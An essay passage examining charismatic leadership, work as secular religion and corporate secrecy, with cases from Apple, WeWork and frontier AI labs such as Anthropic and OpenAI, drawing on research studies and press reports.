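The best evidence that charisma affects behavior comes from an experiment in *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021). An agency hired temporary workers in Birmingham, England, to prepare letters for a hospital's fundraising campaign, and an actor gave each group one of two versions of a short speech about the campaign. The versions had similar content and length, but the charismatic one used 44 metaphors, stories, contrasts and similar devices in 48 sentences, while the other used 16 in 41. The workers then took the materials home, so they could not influence one another.

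| Group | Envelopes completed per worker |
|---|---|
| Standard speech, fixed pay | 231 |
| Charismatic speech, fixed pay | 271 |
| Standard speech, plus 12 pence for each envelope over 220 | 278 |

In an experiment with 106 workers, a charismatic speech raised output by about 17%, nearly as much as a bonus did, without reducing the quality of the work. The small sample makes the exact size of the effect uncertain. In later laboratory experiments, people watched a speech and then decided how much to contribute to a common pool. The effect was largest, about 19%, when they watched the speech together.

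Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey. But the workers had a simple task that was clearly worth doing, so the experiment can't show whether a charismatic speaker would have kept them from noticing a bad plan. The paper cites an earlier experiment by d'Adda and others in which letting leaders communicate with their followers often led to more cheating. Charisma may make people do more of whatever the leader wants.

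### Chief executives' charisma and company results

The evidence is weaker for whole companies. Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues (2006), in *Does CEO charisma matter?*, surveyed 770 senior managers about 128 chief executives of large American companies. Managers were more likely to see a chief executive as charismatic after the company had done well, which may fit Weber's view that followers judge a prophet by results. But companies did no better after managers had rated the chief executive as charismatic. Some earlier research had suggested that charisma helps in uncertain markets, but Agle and colleagues did not find this either.

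Henry Tosi and co-authors reported in 2004 that charismatic chief executives received more pay, though their companies were no more profitable. In the University of Florida's *UF Research* (2003), Tosi describes a study in which a chief executive's charisma influenced stock analysts' recommendations but did not make them more accurate.

LSE's *When do charismatic leaders rise to the top job* reports that charisma matters most when an organization's performance is unclear, because people then give a charismatic leader the benefit of the doubt. At an AI lab, safety is much harder to judge than a model's ability to write code, so a leader's charisma could have the most influence on judgments about safety, where a mistake would be worst.

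Too much charisma may also make leaders less effective. Jasmine Vergauwe and four co-authors gave 306 leaders a personality test and asked 4,345 of their coworkers how effective they were. Their summary, *Too Much Charisma Can Make Leaders Look Less Effective* (2017), reprinted by Hogan Assessments, reports that coworkers' ratings rose with charisma up to about the 60th percentile and then fell, while leaders' ratings of themselves kept rising. A second group of 287 leaders showed the same pattern, and coworkers said the most charismatic ones neglected day-to-day operations. The full paper, *The double-edged sword of leader charisma* (2018), adds that the decline began at a higher level of charisma among well-adjusted leaders.

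Hogan sells the test, which measures charisma by how "bold, colorful, mischievous, and imaginative" a person is. Mischievousness may therefore account for some of the decline.

### How charisma can distort judgment

The management scholar Jay Conger described the "dark side" of charismatic leadership in 1990, and Dennis Tourish later developed a similar argument. To illustrate the mechanisms they describe, suppose an admired founder announces that a revolutionary battery will be ready by Christmas.

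A founder developing a new battery may confuse what they want with what customers want, or with what chemistry allows. Conger thought charismatic leaders were prone to this because they invest so much of themselves in a vision. An engineer who expects the battery to take three years might tell a manager, who passes this on as "some schedule risk". Tourish argues that employees routinely exaggerate how much they agree with their bosses, and that bosses tend to believe them. The founder therefore hears almost no criticism and concludes that the few remaining critics are difficult people.

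After a while, the engineers stop forming their own views about the schedule and wait to hear what the founder thinks. This dependence makes succession hard. Deputies who have spent ten years carrying out someone else's ideas have had little practice developing their own, and those who had good ideas may have left.

All this is plausible, and people often apply it to Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos and Adam Neumann at WeWork. But most of the evidence comes from cases that ended badly, and some founders who ignored sensible advice were right.

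### Steve Jobs's "reality distortion field"

In 1981, Bud Tribble, who managed the software for Apple's Macintosh computer, said that Jobs had a "reality distortion field", a phrase from *Star Trek*. Andy Hertzfeld, a programmer who had just joined the project, tells the story on his website, Folklore. Tribble showed him a schedule that had the Macintosh shipping in less than a year, and Hertzfeld said this was impossible. Tribble agreed, but said that Jobs wouldn't accept anything else because of his reality distortion field. Tribble said Jobs could convince people of practically anything, though the effect wore off when he left the room.

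Bud Tribble used the phrase "reality distortion field" partly to warn a new colleague about Steve Jobs. The team missed Jobs's deadline for shipping the Macintosh by two years. People now often use the phrase to praise Jobs for getting his engineers to do the impossible.

A later deadline worked better. In January 1984, about a week before the software had to go to the factory, the programmers told Jobs on a conference call that they needed up to two more weeks. He calmly refused and told them to make it as good as they could. They worked through most nights and finished on the morning it was due. They were exhausted, but they knew the code and had only a few problems left, so extra effort could get it done in time. In 1981 they still had a whole computer to invent, and no amount of persuasion could have made ten months enough.

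Jobs's denial did harm later that year. The Macintosh had too little memory and too few programs, and its sales fell far below his forecasts. Hertzfeld warned him that the software team was demoralized and that Burrell Smith, who had designed the main circuit board, was close to quitting. Jobs replied that the team was doing great and that Hertzfeld was out of touch. Smith resigned within months. Jobs left Apple in September 1985, after losing a power struggle with the chief executive, John Sculley.

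Jobs also showed some of the traits of a socialized leader. The Macintosh team gave an annual award to the person who had best stood up to him, and he liked the idea. But his staff sometimes found it easier to hide things from him than to confront him. When he told them to replace Sony with Alps as the supplier of disk drives, they thought Alps would be late and secretly kept working with Sony. They once hid a visiting Sony engineer in a closet when Jobs walked in. Alps was late, and Jobs thanked them for disobeying him. Their deception saved the product, but a company can't rely on employees to be right whenever they hide something from their leader.

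Conger's prediction about succession did not come true at Apple after Jobs died in 2011. Tim Cook, a quiet operations specialist, had already run much of the company for years. Under him, Apple's market value grew from about $350 billion to more than $3 trillion.

### Dario Amodei's talks and memos

Of the frontier lab leaders, Amodei seems to make the most deliberate effort to shape what employees believe. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes his methods. Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour, with a three- or four-page document, about products, geopolitics and the AI industry. Employees call this a Dario Vision Quest, a name he at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. He also takes questions, and writes essays and long messages on Slack, the company's chat system.

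House's theory describes this well, including the ideological goals. Much of the staff also hears the talk together, and in the laboratory a charismatic speech worked best when people heard it together. Reasonable people disagree about whether AI will inevitably surpass humans and whether the United States must limit China's AI development. The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, reports that Amodei's output has made both beliefs, among others, seem obvious and righteous inside the company.

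The Information published a long profile of Amodei in August 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates into Chinese. In it, an investor calls Amodei more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Investors who say this may mostly mean that he cares less about profit than they would like. Another investor had listed as a risk that Amodei might not really want to make money. This fits Weber's view that charismatic leaders are indifferent to economic calculation, but we can learn little from the investors' remarks about whether an employee can contradict Amodei.

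The Information's profile has better, though mixed, evidence on that question. Almost nobody interviewed could name an important influence on Amodei beyond his sister Daniela, the other co-founders and his wife. Investors complained that he ignored experienced outsiders even during serious trouble, such as the company's conflict with the Pentagon. Several of his main advisers had already chosen to follow him once, since they were co-founders who had worked under him at OpenAI and left with him. However, the co-founders have also said no to him or those close to him. When the woman he later married discussed taking a job at Anthropic or raising a fund to invest in it, the other co-founders didn't accept the arrangement because of the relationship.

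The profile also describes a meeting at which Anthropic's economists presented a rough model of a "singularity", the point at which AI starts to automate invention. In the model, a slow singularity would add half a percentage point to American growth, and a fast one would add four points, with much higher unemployment. Amodei said this matched what he had already thought. He may have been right. But economists who have listened to their chief executive discuss the singularity twice a month also know which results will seem sensible to him, and that knowledge can affect their assumptions even if they are honest.

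Amodei says he wants a reputation for "telling the company the truth about what's happening" and that he acknowledges problems. Some evidence supports this. In a leaked 2025 memo about taking money from Gulf states, he told staff that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that the company would look hypocritical. Vendrov also found the early leadership responsive to criticism, and employees joke that Amodei has a derangement syndrome about Sam Altman. But a leader can be candid with employees without their being candid in return, and even a completely honest talk can leave everyone who hears it thinking the same thing.

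Anthropic may have avoided one of the weaknesses Vergauwe and her co-authors found, because Dario Amodei mostly leaves pay and organizational matters to Daniela Amodei. Succession would be a harder problem, since it isn't obvious who else could give a Dario Vision Quest.

### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Altman's charisma is one possible reason they signed, but there are others. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, the board had barely explained its decision, and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out.

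Senior staff had challenged Altman, though not to his face. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had sent the board a 52-page memo accusing him of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever later testified that he kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear. After the board removed Altman, Sutskever signed the letter asking for his return. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whoever was right, an organization has a problem with criticism if its chief scientist thinks he has to criticize the CEO in secret. In everyday research, OpenAI seems much less dependent on one person. French-Owen, the engineer who helped build Codex, described it as very "bottoms-up", with good ideas coming from anywhere and leaders often joining in on Slack.

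There is less public evidence about Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has led it for most of its history. He has a grand vision, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He put John Jumper, a recent recruit, in charge of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the two later shared a Nobel Prize. Howell and Avolio would count that in his favor. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They felt able to sign, but their complaint was largely with Google, which owns the lab. Because Google can overrule Hassabis, he has less power to make everyone defer to him or to give his staff what they ask for.

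Elon Musk has the clearest record of punishing criticism. SpaceX fired employees over a 2022 open letter that criticized him. That November, he publicly fired a Twitter engineer, Eric Frohnhoefer, who had contradicted him on Twitter about why the app was slow. The newsletter Platformer reported that in early 2023 he fired another engineer who suggested that fewer people were seeing his posts because public interest in him had declined. Employees who saw these firings would have learned to avoid giving him explanations he didn't want to hear.

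Yet Musk also tells his engineers to question every requirement, including his own, and in 2018 he admitted that too much automation at Tesla had been his mistake. He was also realistic when he told Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind. He seems more willing to hear that a machine doesn't work than that he is the problem. This openness to technical criticism could serve him well at a rocket company, where bad designs tend to fail visibly, but at an AI lab some of the most important objections are about what the person in charge intends to do with the technology.

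## Company missions in spiritual terms, from WeWork to AI

Founders sometimes describe what they intend to do in terms that sound more like a religion than a business plan. In a 2002 article, the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Deepa Vaidyanath argued that a work organization can become a "secular religion", which does for its employees much of what a church does for its members, but without a god. It has to offer them four things:

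- a cosmology, meaning an account of how the world works and what matters in it;
- an identity, which tells them who they are;
- belonging, among people who see the world the same way;
- transcendence, a connection with something larger than themselves.

An engineer at SpaceX could find all four at work. The company's case for settling Mars provides the cosmology, and the engineer is one of the few people working to get there. An accountant at a paper mill may find belonging at work but will probably look elsewhere for the rest.

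Ashforth and Vaidyanath also saw risks. A person can come to depend too much on one employer for meaning as well as money, and managers can exploit that devotion for ordinary commercial ends. A company is also a less dependable place to put one's faith than a church, because it can lay people off after a bad quarter.

### Work as religion in Silicon Valley

The sociologist Carolyn Chen argues in *Work Pray Code* (2022) that work is already replacing religion in Silicon Valley. Chen spent over five years interviewing more than 100 technology and human resources professionals there, according to Publishers Weekly. Some had been active in a church before they moved for a job, then drifted away once the job took up their evenings. Their companies gave them meals, friends, meditation teachers and coaches who asked about their purpose. Chen told WBUR (2022) that the workplace was "the last meaningful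 institution standing".

Chen says of these people, in a line that KQED quotes, that "work is where they find their souls", and doesn't think they are selling them. Chen worries more about everybody else, because people who get their community from an employer have less time for politics, neighbors or a congregation, and less need of them.

The interviews can't show how much of this the companies caused. Silicon Valley was unusually secular anyway. Christianity Today cites Pew figures showing that 35% of adults in the San Francisco Bay Area had no religious affiliation. Some of them may have looked for meaning at work because they had never found it in church, but that doesn't explain why other people stopped going to church after they arrived.

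Much of the writing on workplace spirituality is enthusiastic. *How Does Religion Matter and Why?*, an article in *Organization Science*, objects that this writing seems to assume religion is harmless at work. Peter Case and Jonathan Gosling are more critical in *The Spiritual Organization*, complaining that companies and many scholars treat spirituality as a resource for raising output. They add a new type, the spiritual organization, to Etzioni's three kinds of control. Such an organization tries to manage employees' souls as well as their minds and feelings. But they also suggest that employees may use the workplace for their own spiritual purposes. For example, an engineer might take the company's meditation class and then decide to work less.

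### WeWork

WeWork, which Adam Neumann co-founded in 2010, described an ordinary business in spiritual terms. It took out long leases on office buildings, added fashionable furniture and free beer, and rented the space to other companies, according to a 2019 news report preserved by News Sniffer. When it tried to sell shares to the public in August 2019, the second line of its prospectus summary was "Our mission is to elevate the world's consciousness", according to Mashayekhi (2019), in *Reading WeWork’s S-1 Is Like Staring Into Adam Neumann’s Soul*. WeWork dedicated the document to "the energy of we".

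The company also tried to provide a sense of belonging. It held summer camps with tents, alcohol, well-known musicians and speeches by its founders. In 2018 it took thousands of employees to a field in southern England for one. Former employees have said attendance was compulsory.

In January 2019 the Japanese investment group SoftBank invested in WeWork at a valuation of $47 billion. The company had lost $1.93 billion on sales of $1.82 billion the year before, according to Fortune (2019). IWG, an older, profitable company that also rented out offices, was worth less than $5 billion.

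Outside investors were unimpressed by the prospectus. Neumann resigned as chief executive in September, and within a week WeWork withdrew the offering. SoftBank rescued the company, which listed its shares in 2021 at a valuation of about $9 billion and went bankrupt in November 2023.

The mission probably helped persuade investors that they were buying something bigger than office rental. It also gave WeWork a convenient reason to spend money. Fortune reported that the company had spent more than $40 million on a series of contests, which it called a "critical means" of expressing its values.

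But cheap capital explains a lot without any spirituality. WeWork had raised more than $12 billion, so it could keep signing leases for years without making a profit. Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, reportedly told Neumann that he wasn't being crazy enough. Uber lost $1.8 billion in 2018, almost as much as WeWork, though on far higher sales. Its investors accepted this even though Uber did not promise to raise people's consciousness.

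Weak governance explains why nobody inside stopped him. Neumann's shares carried 20 votes each. He was also one of the company's landlords, and in the first half of 2019 it paid $4.2 million to entities affiliated with him, according to the CFA Institute (2019), a professional body for investment analysts. One odd clause linked the mission to the founder's control. If Neumann and his wife Rebekah didn't give $1 billion to charity within ten years, they would lose some votes per share. Charles Elson, a governance scholar, pointed out in Lincoln Daily News' *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach* that the family would remain in control of the company whatever happened.

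WeWork went bankrupt four years after Neumann left. By then the pandemic had emptied offices and interest rates had risen, but the company still owed rent on leases signed during his time. So the mission probably contributed to the failure mainly by making it easier to raise money and excuse warning signs.

Facebook had a similar combination of mission and founder control when it went public in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg told investors he had built it "to accomplish a social mission", to make the world more open and connected, and he controlled more than half the votes. But a lofty mission and a founder nobody could remove didn't ruin Facebook, because its business made money, including a profit of $1 billion the year before it went public.

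### Missions that depend on facts

WeWork's mission of raising the world's consciousness described an ordinary product in spiritual terms. Customers would have had the same desks without it, and no experiment could have shown whether the company was achieving it. By contrast, the mission of a charity that vaccinates children against measles depends on testable claims about the disease and the vaccine. If those claims are true, devotion to the work makes sense, even if it looks fanatical to a stranger.

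AI labs' missions resemble the charity's in this respect. If AI could soon outperform people at nearly everything, and might kill them, it would be strange if the people building it were relaxed. But high stakes are not evidence that a claim is true. Heaven's Gate's beliefs would also have mattered enormously if a spacecraft had been coming. The important questions are whether outsiders can find evidence for a group's claims and whether anything could persuade its members that they are wrong.

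A company with this kind of mission can still have WeWork's other problems. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) reports that seven Anthropic founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. A separate trust appoints most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule it with employees' support. Anthropic is in much better financial shape than WeWork was. Mowshowitz calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and has $131 billion on hand. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, which could become as much of a problem as WeWork's leases if customers went elsewhere.

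### Superintelligence and "AGI"

The labs' most basic belief is that AI will become superintelligent, exceeding human abilities across the board. Outsiders can check much of this by using the models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. In 2016, a founder's promise of this might have sounded as irrational as Neumann's claims.

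OpenAI's version of the belief centers on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People at the company often talk about AGI less dryly than that. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI". In 2023 Sam Altman described the company's ultimate product as "magic intelligence in the sky", as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) reports. He may have been half joking about cloud computing.

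The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, which OpenAI would reach once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. People can work hard for a goal that means both magic and a profit target, but they will struggle to say when they have reached it or whether they were wrong about it.

Zuckerberg mocked this kind of talk in 2024, when he said unnamed rivals seemed to "think they're creating God or something". A year later he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". Meta's researchers may not feel much devotion to that mission, but Zuckerberg now makes a similar prediction about the technology.

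### Catastrophe

The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to check, because nobody can run history many times and count the disasters, so estimates of the risk are matters of judgment. In a 2022 memo, which court records later revealed, Dario Amodei put the chance that AGI would lead to humanity's "destruction or permanent stunting" at 20 to 30%. Nolan gives Amodei's more recent range for AI destroying humanity as 10 to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded", as Fortune reported in October 2026. Other eminent researchers are frightened, including Geoffrey Hinton,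 who has no lab to promote.

WeWork's prospectus promised enlightenment, while Anthropic's warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) found that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. Securities law rewards companies for listing everything that could go wrong, so the length may reflect legal caution as much as belief. The document was alarming by Wall Street's standards but milder than what Amodei had told his own staff. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of extinction, thought it played down the danger so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company.

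Kate Aronoff, a climate reporter, argues in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* that the talk of catastrophe is self-serving and that Amodei, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. The warnings do make the product sound powerful, but they also have a downside for Anthropic. Some fund managers wished Amodei would "stop scaring everyone", according to The Information's profile, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. The profile also reports that when the finance team complained about the cost of filters against bioweapons, he insisted on keeping them. Fortune (2026) called one of his essays both a marketing message and an "impassioned prophecy", which seems fair. Neumann may have been sincere too, so sincerity does little to distinguish Amodei from him.

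Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who builds such a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway has a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances, and he thinks Amodei falls short of this. Asked on television in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That is hard to reconcile with the 25% figure, unless he meant something narrower or had become more hopeful.

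### Beliefs treated as obvious at Anthropic

According to a Washington Post investigation quoted by Slashdot, people inside Anthropic treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. The Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos, including current and former employees.

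Amodei's January 2026 essay calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Yet he rejects the idea that catastrophe is inevitable, according to Fortune. Together these beliefs give employees a reason to build powerful AI and to do it carefully. If powerful AI were avoidable, they might have a duty not to build it, and if disaster were certain, there would be no point in being careful. A former employee described the next step in this reasoning to the Post: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power".

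The belief that powerful AI is inevitable is also unusually hard for a lab to test, because every model the lab releases makes it look truer. An employee could reasonably think other companies would build powerful AI anyway. But the belief excuses so much that a careful company would want people to keep challenging it, and according to the Post, it is now taken for granted.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's staff as a mixture of true believers and people drawn by the stock market listing. One person close to Amodei told The Information that employees can argue with him on Slack and he will answer "in good faith as a peer". If that's typical, the company has a way to correct its beliefs, though employees still have to think to question the ones that seem obvious.

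### Possible consciousness and rumors of worship

The claim that Claude might be conscious is more cautious than it sounds, because it asserts only a possibility. Amodei has said that nobody knows whether the models are conscious. Huxiu's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher who works on the question for Anthropic put the chance at about 15%. Philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires, so someone could defend a much higher or lower figure. The model's own statements are poor evidence, because Anthropic's training influences how Claude describes itself.

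Anthropic has acted on the possibility. It conducts "retirement interviews" with old models and has promised to preserve them. It has banned users from sustained and needless cruelty to its models, and in the document that sets out Claude's values it apologizes for any harm it may have done them. It has also discussed the models with a Catholic priest and a rabbi, and had a psychiatrist talk to Claude for 20 hours. Huxiu finds all this ironic because Amodei had warned, in the same month as the apology, against thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way.

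There is some irony in this, but many of these steps are simple precautions that make sense even if the chance that Claude is conscious is only 15%. Hospitals also consult clergy about hard cases, and that doesn't make them religious institutions. The precautions would be more worrying if employees who thought Claude was just software couldn't say so, but there is little public evidence about whether they can.

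In September 2026 an unverified rumor spread that some Anthropic engineers worship Claude. Tech Times UK traces it to Sean Thomas, a writer for *The Spectator*, who passed it on as talk in Silicon Valley. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Mocks Rivals for 'Creating God'* (2026) also calls it unverified, and neither outlet produced a witness. The rumor also fits badly with Anthropic's public treatment of Claude as something that might be harmed, which included asking a psychiatrist to examine it.

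## Secrecy and compartmentalization at Apple and in AI labs

Rumors like the one about engineers worshipping Claude spread partly because few outsiders know what happens inside an AI lab. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906), the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that people tend to assume, mistakenly, that anything secret must be important, and that their imaginations then exaggerate it.

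Secrets also affect the people who keep them. Simmel noticed that children boast of knowing something others don't, sometimes when they have no secret. Excluding other people makes information feel more valuable and gives those who have it a special position, whatever the information is. An engineer may feel trusted and important because she is one of only twelve people who can read a memo, even if the memo is about packaging. So a company that uses secrecy to protect information also creates insiders, who have higher status than their colleagues and a reason to be loyal to whoever let them in.

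*Secrecy at Work*, by the organization scholars Jana Costas and Christopher Grey, builds on Simmel and treats secrecy as something people in an organization do continually. It distinguishes formal secrecy, which relies on contracts, badges and lists of who may know what, from informal secrecy, which relies on insiders knowing what not to mention. For example, an engineer whose contract forbids her to describe a new chip may also know not to say at lunch that the director's favorite project is failing, though no contract forbids it. Costas and Grey compare formal secrecy to walls and corridors, because it sets out how information may travel as well as where it must stop. They also argue that companies sometimes keep formal secrets without a clear or necessary reason.

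### How Apple keeps secrets from its own staff

Most companies hide new products from competitors. Apple also relies on compartmentalization, which means limiting what employees know to what their own task requires. *This is how Apple keeps the secrets* (Lashinsky, 2012), an extract from the book *Inside Apple*, describes how this worked under Steve Jobs. Employees could tell that a secret project had begun when new walls went up and their badges stopped opening certain doors. Before discussing a secret in a meeting, they had to be sure that everyone present was "disclosed" on it, meaning cleared to know about it. Some employees could enter rooms that their bosses couldn't. Apple had no organization charts, and new members of a team had to earn their manager's trust before they learned everything the team was doing.

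Apple hired some people without telling them what their jobs would be. Bob Borchers, who marketed the first iPhone, recalled that half the people at his orientation couldn't say what they were working on. Wired reported in 2008 that Apple had kept the phone's hardware and software teams apart. The hardware engineers tested circuits with fake software, and only about 30 senior people had seen the phone before Jobs announced it.

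Apple fired employees who leaked information. In a 2018 memo that leaked to Bloomberg, it told staff that it had caught 29 leakers the previous year and that the authorities had arrested 12 of them. Employees also repeated a story that security agents listened for loose talk at a restaurant next to the campus. Lashinsky points out that the story kept people quiet whether or not it was true.

Lashinsky calls Apple's internal culture "cultish", and one engineer said that work was his colleagues' "true religion". But the secrecy mostly covered products. An Apple engineer who couldn't tell his wife about a phone could still tell her that he hated his job, so the secrecy fell well short of the control over all communication that Lifton described.

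### What secrecy gained and cost

The clearest gain from secrecy was publicity. Apple's head of security told new employees that a surprise launch was worth millions of dollars in press coverage. Secrecy also gave competitors less time to respond and protected sales of existing products. Apple said that rumors of a new iPhone in 2011 had hurt sales of the old one.

The claim that secrecy helps people work is weaker. According to Lashinsky, employees who can't interfere in one another's projects have more time for their own, and they know too little to play office politics. But most of his evidence comes from people who worked at Apple, and the company's enormous success may have made its odd habits look useful (the halo effect). *Legitimating Organisational Secrecy*, an article about how managers justify keeping planned changes secret, cites studies in which secrecy hindered collaboration.

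The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that on the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, his group of young technicians ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they began inventing better methods and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and the technicians would have improved with practice anyway. But people who know what a calculation is for can think of ways to improve it.

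Apple's secrecy was also stressful. One former employee told Lashinsky that Jobs's threats to prosecute leakers had given them nightmares.

### Legal challenges to Apple's confidentiality rules

The law that the fired SpaceX engineers relied on also protects employees who discuss their pay with one another, so a company that treats nearly everything as confidential can easily break it. A notice to Apple's employees from the NLRB, the labor board in that case, quotes a definition of confidential information as "anything not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple". Taken literally, this definition would include an employee's own salary.

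Ashley Gjovik, a former senior engineering manager, filed charges in 2021 alleging that Apple's rules deterred employees from discussing subjects such as pay equity and sex discrimination (Insurance Journal, 2024). Apple settled the case in April 2025 and agreed not to enforce its old definition of "proprietary information" nationwide (Bloomberg Law, *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal*, 2025). It revised its policies to make clear that wages, hours and working conditions are not confidential. Gjovik (2026) accuses Apple of breaking that settlement, partly by imposing confidentiality on testimony about working conditions. The NLRB's docket lists this new charge as open (NLRB, *Apple Inc*).

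Another case concerned an email that Tim Cook sent to all staff in September 2021, after reporters learned what managers had told employees about pay equity at an internal meeting. Cook wrote that "people who leak confidential information do not belong here". In January 2025 the board's prosecutors alleged that this email, Apple's confidentiality rules and its firing of the activist Janneke Parrish had all violated employees' rights. They withdrew these claims in September, after President Trump replaced the agency's general counsel, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The new general counsel's office dropped or narrowed many other cases, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that Apple's conduct was legal. The rest of the case is still open, and NLRB's *Apple, Inc* lists an order from February 2026.

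Amar Bhakta, an Apple employee, sued the company in California in December 2024, accusing it of monitoring and censoring staff outside work. Apple told Semafor that it disagreed and that it trains employees every year on their right to discuss working conditions (Fortune, 2024). The judge deferred a decision in May 2025 (Daily Journal, *'New-fangled' resolution considered in Apple PAGA lawsuit*, 2025).

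Broad confidentiality can also increase what people lose by leaving. Apple sued OpenAI in mid-2026 for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI countersued in November. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that Apple can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2026) reports that Apple rejects this and maintains that OpenAI employees deliberately took its confidential technology. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI says it has hired 400 people from Apple, so fear of a lawsuit hasn't stopped everyone from leaving.

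These disputes fit Costas and Grey's view that formal secrecy can spread beyond what a company needs, since employees can discuss their pay without spoiling a surprise launch.

### Whether compartmentalization hides mistakes

Critics of compartmentalization argue that it makes mistakes harder to find because people outside a project can't check it and people inside can't see how it connects with other work. They also say that everyone has to rely on loyalty where they would normally check the work.

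Apple's experience supports the worry that secrecy can keep outsiders from noticing faults. In 2010 customers found that the iPhone 4 could lose its signal when they held it in a certain way. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had disguised the test phones it gave to phone companies, so testers couldn't handle them normally and were less likely to notice the problem. Bloomberg reported that an Apple antenna engineer had warned about the design early on, which Jobs denied. If the warning was real, secrecy was only part of the problem, because managers knew of the fault and went ahead anyway.

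Apple Maps is a clearer example. It came out in 2012 with so many errors that Cook apologized. Eddy Cue, the executive who took it over, later told Fast Company that the maps had looked good to people living around Apple's headquarters, and that the company had never been able to test them with many users. Apple has since let the public test its software before release.

The Manhattan Project shows how dangerous it can be when people don't know how their work connects with everyone else's. Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* describes a uranium purification plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and believed they would never have that much in one place. Nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist, happened to notice how they were storing it. Robert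 Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, then sent Feynman to tell them that the laboratory couldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the material behaved. The engineers redesigned the plant.

The claim that loyalty replaces verification is the weakest of the three, at least at Apple. Simmel argued that people can't trust someone they know nothing about and don't need to trust someone they know everything about. Engineers in any large company are in between, because nobody can check everything. Within a project, Apple's employees criticized one another ferociously. One observer told Lashinsky that it was considered fine to "shred somebody" for the sake of a better product. A few executives could also see all the pieces. So Apple kept checking its work but left the overall check to very few people. That is risky if those people are all under a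 founder's reality distortion field, and much worse if they are hiding the fault themselves, as executives were at the blood-testing company Theranos.

Apple's defenders can reply that its products stop being secret once they go on sale. Customers found the iPhone 4's fault within days, so secrecy only delayed the discovery, and Apple gave them free cases. This is a good defense for a phone, because its faults are usually easy to see and cheap to fix.

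Ending compartmentalization wouldn't be enough to catch every mistake. In *Open secrets*, Adams and Balfour (2011) argue that people at NASA and the energy company Enron failed to recognize dangers that were hardly hidden. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers and managers had known for years about damage to the seals in its rocket boosters. They had come to accept the damage because earlier flights had returned safely.

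### Silos and reduced publication at the AI labs

OpenAI's name once reflected a plan to share its research. In its 2018 charter, the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the earlier policy of openness had been wrong.

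Internally, OpenAI adopted a system much like Apple's disclosure system. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that staff who worked on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before talking about it in shared areas. French-Owen, who helped build Codex, described OpenAI as very secretive and wrote that its Slack workspaces had different permissions. But he also described bottom-up research, which suggests that the tents hadn't stopped people from working together.

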